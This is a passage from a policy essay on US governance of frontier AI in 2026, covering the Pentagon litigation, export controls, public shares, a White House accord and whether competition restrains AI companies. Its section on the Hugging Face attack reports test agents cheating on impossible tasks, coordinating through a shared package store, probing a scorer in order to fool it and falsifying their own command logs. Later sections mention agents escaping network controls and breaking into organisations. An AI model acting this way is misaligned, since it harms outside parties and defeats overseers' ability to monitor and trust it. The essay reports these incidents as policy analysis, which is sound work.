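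The government could fairly answer that removing a sentence from a contract does not require a new product. The court found that the ban on the two uses was purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see what the Pentagon asked the model. The same fact helped Anthropic in its lawsuit, because it showed that the company could not interfere with military operations. The government's answer would be weaker if Claude refused a task because of its training. Anthropic would then have to train a different model, and it could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say and do.

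The Act probably cannot create a centralised project. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. A President who tried to merge the AI companies by decree would face the same objection. He could achieve part of the same result with priority orders and an agreement between the companies that the Act would shield from antitrust claims. That would look much like the "voluntary" merger in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

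### The litigation

The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What mattered most | The government was punishing criticism and had no real evidence of a sabotage risk | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, whatever its reasons |
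| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had penalised the company without first giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, in which it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The judge added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

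Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) makes the best short case for the other side. Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, agrees that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does little to justify Hegseth's original announcement, which would have stopped a military contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work.

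The Justice Department did not defend a ban that broad in court. According to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department conceded that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Defense Department, and could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Defense Department separately told them not to.

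The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the court upheld the designation. The majority, two Trump appointees, accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports their view that the statute in their case depends on what a supplier does, not why. They also had "no quarrel" with the conclusions reached in California.

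The two decisions can largely be reconciled because they concern different models. Judge Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model the Pentagon already had, which is nothing, while the appeals court considered how Anthropic might design the next one. The appeals court's reasoning could apply widely, though. If training a model to refuse certain tasks makes its developer a supply-chain risk, then the law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose might also qualify, since they would have built-in restrictions against carrying out an official's illegal requests. In seeking a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

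Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample for that prediction. For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use the model.

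Anthropic got this far because it was a private company. It had its own lawyers, revenue from other customers to pay them, and a constitutional right to criticise the government. If the director of a centralised project raised the same two objections, the courts would have no contract to interpret and no company to protect from retaliation. This strengthens Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion, though their argument does not depend on it. When there are several private developers, there are people who can sue and customers who can leave.

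### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The government was responsible for the suspension of Fable 5 in June, although it did not order Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive against use by foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to make sure it complied.

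An American official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it abroad, so a company whose software sent requests to Fable 5 in the background would have had to worry about the nationality of its staff and customers.

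Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company called the flaws found this way minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a product to defend, but the directive gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little besides the company's account to judge by.

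Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the dispute had gone to court, Anthropic would have been in a worse position than it was against the Pentagon. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the statute that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. If Commerce relied on that law, as it usually does for such controls, Anthropic would have had to rely on constitutional claims.

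Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or go to a competitor during those weeks. If a Pre-Training Project had been the only source of frontier models, one directive could have interrupted every advanced AI product in the country. That power would be useful in a real emergency, but a charter should require written reasons and an early expiry date for any such order.

### Public shares in AI companies

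Owning shares in AI companies would give the government another kind of influence. OpenAI has reportedly offered to put 5% of its shares into public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that would acquire half of each large AI company through a 50% tax paid in stock.

In 2025 the U.S. government gained more control over U.S. Steel with one share than over the chip maker Intel with hundreds of millions, so the size of a holding is a poor guide to how much control it gives. In June, when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel, the government received a single "golden share" that lets the President veto decisions such as moving production abroad. In August it took about 10% of Intel, but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

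| Holding | Voting power | What the government could do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% | Votes with the directors, with limited exceptions | Sell the shares |
| U.S. Steel, one golden share | Vetoes over listed decisions | Block those decisions |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 5% | Up to 5%, if the shares carry votes | Probably sue over neglect of the company's public purpose |
| Sanders's fund, 50% | Half, with board seats | Block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders |

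Even a 5% voting stake in OpenAI would not let its holder choose directors, because the company's nonprofit foundation appoints them under the structure adopted in October 2025. The stake might be more useful in court. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% sue if the directors fail to do so. A public body with 5% could therefore bring such a suit, which ordinary citizens cannot.

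Giving the fund half the shares would be different because no cash would leave the business, though the drafting would need care. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones to the fund, the fund would own only a third of the total. To give the fund half, the company would have to issue 100 new shares, which would halve the portion of the company that each existing share represents.

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. In practice it could nearly always outvote them, because some shareholders never vote. If the owners of a tenth of the other shares did not vote, the fund would have about 53% of the votes cast.

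Unless a statute overrides existing voting arrangements, the fund could own half of a company and still lose key votes. A separate trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders of Google and Meta hold shares with ten votes each.

If the fund did win control, it would own half of several companies that are supposed to restrain one another. An owner gains little when its companies take customers from each other, so the fund would have a reason to discourage competition between them. The President might also control the fund, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably dismiss its managers if they counted as executive officers. He could then use the fund's votes to approve a merger of the AI companies. Sanders wants to reduce the power of a few owners, but his plan could let a later President create a centralised project without most of the public debate it would otherwise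 face. Non-voting shares would avoid this danger and still give the public a share of the profits.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and six technology executives, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to deal with AI risks. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would break no law, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

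He followed it with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) dates to 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor. According to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the members include the Vice President and Hegseth, and the venture capitalist David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

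The task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on how much responsibility the federal government should take for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement. Officials can extend the work or hand it to a permanent agency.

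Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force, at its first meeting, commissioned a study from the President's science advisers. The study will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include who may command the government's own AI systems, but the published description does not require this.

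The members did not discuss new laws or rules. Officials say the charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI risk and calls for improvements the government can make under its existing powers. Clayton emphasizes speed, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that the risk of not being first is high. That belief could support either leaving the companies alone or merging them.

Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports, but announced no deadline or penalty. California's and New York's laws set deadlines and penalties, but for a narrower set of incidents.

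Although the accord has no penalty, the executives who signed it have good reasons to cooperate even with a request that nobody could enforce in court. Before signing, they had seen Commerce interrupt one company's best models on a Friday evening and the Pentagon blacklist the same company. But this kind of pressure depends on which officials are angry and with whom. A company on good terms with the White House could ignore the accord at little risk, while one that is not might suffer for a minor lapse.

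Michael's several roles make this worse. His department buys AI from the companies, is fighting one of them in court and will put the most money into Genesis if Congress agrees. An official in that position should not also be the first to learn of every company's failures. The reports could go at the same time to an office that does no purchasing, with copies to senior members of Congress from both parties.

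An accord of this kind would achieve even less with a centralised project. The companies at least made promises to another party, whereas if the government owned the project, the President would be signing for both parties.

### After the November elections

The task force will report to a President who faces a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026. The new members' terms begin on 3 January, about six weeks before the later of the two possible deadlines.

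They can investigate without Trump's consent, for example through a joint select committee on AI. Legislating is harder, because Trump would probably veto Sanders's proposals, including the bill he shares with Representative Greg Casar, and a plan to take half of the country's AI companies is unlikely to get enough votes to override a veto. Many Republicans share Thierer's objection to any public shareholding, soft or hard, though Trump's own purchase of Intel shares has made it awkward for them to call every such stake socialism.

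Congress has more leverage over laws that the administration needs. When the Defense Production Act next comes up for renewal, Congress could specify whether a priority order may override a supplier's limits on use. It could also amend the export control law to require Commerce to give written reasons within a few days of cutting off a model that Americans are already using.

Genesis may be the easiest place to start. Gil calls it a ten-year effort that cannot reach its intended scale without Congress, and he has asked for more money than either chamber wanted to give. In return for funding, Congress could require that the yearly report be sent to it as well as to the President, and that the report cover accidents, dangerous capabilities and the military's share of the work. These requirements would be safest in a statute, passed while Genesis is still small and its director still has to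 ask Congress for money.

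## How well competition between AI companies has worked as a safeguard

Until Congress passes such requirements, Americans depend largely on the AI companies to restrain one another. In arguing against a single project, Hadshar and Davidson assume that rivals will sell good models cheaply, expose one another's mistakes and lose customers when they behave badly. In 2025 and 2026, competition made good models cheap and easy to get. It did much less to expose mistakes, and there is little sign that companies lost customers for behaving badly.

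### Prices, rivals and open models

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Since an Anthropic model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and a typical leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The count is by model, so it includes any case where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one, and it doesn't measure how long any one company stayed ahead. The lead sometimes passes between companies, as when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index in November.

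Models with published weights add to the pressure, because a company can't charge much for an ability that its customers will soon be able to run on their own computers. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months for general ability, while its *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the delay for cybersecurity was six to seven months. The best open model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, so an American centralised project would not remove it from the market. It would be a weaker alternative than today's American rivals, though, because Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

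The price of a given ability has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Competition explains only part of this, because better chips and algorithms cut costs for everyone, and even a monopoly would pass on some of the saving. In the earlier pricing example, if the running cost falls from 20 to 10, a monopoly passes on half the saving, cutting its price from 60 to 55, while five competing companies pass on five-sixths of it, cutting theirs from about 33 to 25.

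More direct evidence comes from autumn 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of its newest models to win business from Anthropic. Sky News Arabia, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some firms had begun to look for cheaper alternatives to Claude. It also reported that from July to September, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Anthropic took in $17 billion and lost $567 million over the same period. Part of OpenAI's loss comes from research spending, but prices this low may not last if investors stop covering its losses.

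### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, was the victim of the best-documented AI accident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model. Each AI agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

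Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The core of the attack begins inside OpenAI's test |
| 11–13 July | The agents' attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
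| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to OpenAI's own presentation, the company realized its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

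Hadshar and Davidson expect rival companies to scrutinise one another, but the victim, Hugging Face, found this attack, and none of OpenAI's rivals is known to have helped. OpenAI's monitoring missed it for a week, and the company had also failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did own up within a day of finding the evidence, but by then Hugging Face had published its account and gone to the police, so silence would have been risky.

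Competition between American developers did not help with the investigation either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own servers. Americans can therefore switch to a Chinese model for some purposes, at least when they can run it themselves. This slightly weakens the claim that a single American project would leave its customers with no alternative.

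The most important factor was that an outsider was skilled enough to detect the attack and free to talk about it. A centralised project could also attack an outsider by accident, and its managers might then claim the details were secret. Its charter should therefore guarantee that anyone whose systems the project's AI has entered may say so publicly, and require the project to tell them what it knows about the intrusion.

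### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

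The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. News reports had described them as trying to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier.

Some agents went further and tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made one command look like another. The tampering was small in scale, but it is a reason to have separate software record what a government project's agents do.

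OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover, and it excluded its own handling of the incident and the earlier misbehaviour during training. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI did, however, twice invite the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data.

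An outside body established what the agents had done, but only OpenAI examined why nobody had stopped them. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Competition gives a company little reason to allow this, since the findings might help its rivals. A law could require both private companies and a public project to allow it.

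Customers did not visibly punish OpenAI for the attack. Its revenue that quarter was about 50% higher than in the quarter before. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but with growth that fast, OpenAI had little to fear from its customers. The agents had harmed another company, not the people paying for ChatGPT. Competition is a poor safeguard in such cases because the people harmed are not the customers who could switch to a competitor.

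### Pledges and pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Competition explains this change, because the new policy makes a pause depend on how close rivals are.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. A company that refused might have looked less safe than its rival, so competition may have raised standards in this case.

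But both companies were already under pressure from their own staff. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The attack on Hugging Face was also recent, and many candidates in the approaching election were campaigning against the AI industry. Matching a promise is also easy, and neither company would break a law by abandoning this one.

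Pauses are better evidence than promises because they cost a company time. Several companies paused or delayed work in the second half of 2026, according to their own statements and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Associated Press:

| Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training, and the start of its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
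| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests by outsiders, and some higher-risk training | Safety concerns, after its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| Meta, by mid-September | The release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got past network controls during training |
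| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Accidents and failed tests led to most of these pauses. Competition led to none of them, and it gave each company a reason to carry on. A company whose agents break into other people's computers also risks lawsuits and new regulation, even if it has no rivals. Still, the pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay later in the year show that companies in a race can stop. The pauses were short, and it may have helped that the strongest competitors were having similar trouble at the same time.

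A longer pause would be harder to manage company by company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A company might be willing to slow down if all the others did, but might still gain by continuing while they waited. Hastings-Woodhouse's single project would avoid this problem among domestic companies.

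### Lobbying and elections

Several companies can seek political power as eagerly as one public project could. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than in the same months a year before. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

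The companies' own declarations for the latest quarter total only $5.79 million. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Even so, POGO's figures imply about $18 million in nine months, more than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported in an average year, before adjusting for inflation. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

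Election spending was much larger. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on regulation. The figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
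| Backers include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost. The other side also had expensive failures. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican in that state's Senate race, who lost even though the state is strongly Republican.

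These totals show that competition between AI companies has helped by putting money on both sides of the fight over regulation, although one campaigner told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. When one group of AI investors tried to defeat a legislator for regulating them, people tied to a rival company paid for his defence. A single project that attacked its critics would face no opponent with the same expertise and money.

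Employees also had some influence. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI's staff objected. The company could not easily ignore them, because they could find similar work at a competitor. Staff at a centralised project would lack that leverage.

Voters were probably a stronger restraint than either. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. By election day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Voters could also restrain a centralised project, but only if they knew what it was doing.

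Rivalry between the companies does not protect the public where their interests coincide. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. AI companies could end up defending privileges they share, such as cheap electricity or rules that keep out smaller developers, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac defended theirs. Congress could ban a public project from lobbying much more easily than it could ban private companies. Hadshar and Davidson leave this advantage of rules over competition out of their argument, though it depends on someone enforcing the rules.

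### What could weaken competition

Training could become so expensive that only one company can afford it. At their latest quarterly rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year. Hadshar and Davidson calculate that this could support two developers until each had to spend about $54 billion a year on training. The true limit is lower because the companies also have to pay to run their models, but it would rise as revenue grew. For now OpenAI depends on investors, and in its latest funding round it had raised less than half of its initial $30 billion target, although it was still seeking more.

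AI that speeds up research could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose two companies are seven weeks apart, and research becomes ten times as fast at any company whose models reach a certain level. In the seven weeks after the leader reaches that level, it makes as much progress as it would once have made in 70 weeks, or about 16 months. By comparison, Chinese developers have never been more than 14 months behind American ones on Epoch AI's index since 2023. The second company then speeds up too, but it stays seven weeks behind, and the gap in ability is ten times as large as before. If research only doubled in speed, the gap would equal 14 weeks of progress at the old pace, which a competitor could more easily survive. Customers might not notice either gap if the leader kept its best models to itself.

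Regulation could also reduce the number of rivals, even if its supporters mean well. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes three proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Altman suggests an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Under any of them, the largest companies would start with an advantage, because they already have the lawyers and security teams that approval would require.

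The companies' own efforts to cooperate could do the most damage to competition. Antitrust law makes them cautious about sharing information, even on security. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason for not cooperating more. It adds that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made this problem worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for exchanging information with rivals.

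In 2026 the two agencies asked for advice on new guidelines. The International Center for Law & Economics wants to protect most cooperation between companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, and research cooperation up to 25%. The leading AI companies would probably exceed both limits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposes a separate exemption for AI safety and security, which could cover the leading companies whatever their size. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that protection should depend on market power as well as the kind of cooperation. The firm invests in start-ups and would gain from such a rule, but it is right that an agreement between the largest companies is more dangerous than one between small ones.

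Lawfare suggests a milder change, in which the agencies would announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. That would suit companies that want to warn each other about an attack or share a method for detecting secret loyalties. Customers lose nothing from this kind of cooperation, and an early warning in July would have helped OpenAI's rivals.

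An agreement among AI companies to slow training or delay releases might be the only way out of the prisoner's dilemma, but it would also resemble a cartel that limits supply. While it lasted, customers who disliked one company's model could not turn to a better one, and the companies would have a reason to hide one another's mistakes to keep the agreement alive. The country would have some of the drawbacks of a single project without the board, inspectors or charter that Congress could give such a project. Companies should therefore need a public authority's approval for such an agreement, which should have a published text and an expiry date. The approval should also forbid them to discuss prices, customers or hiring.
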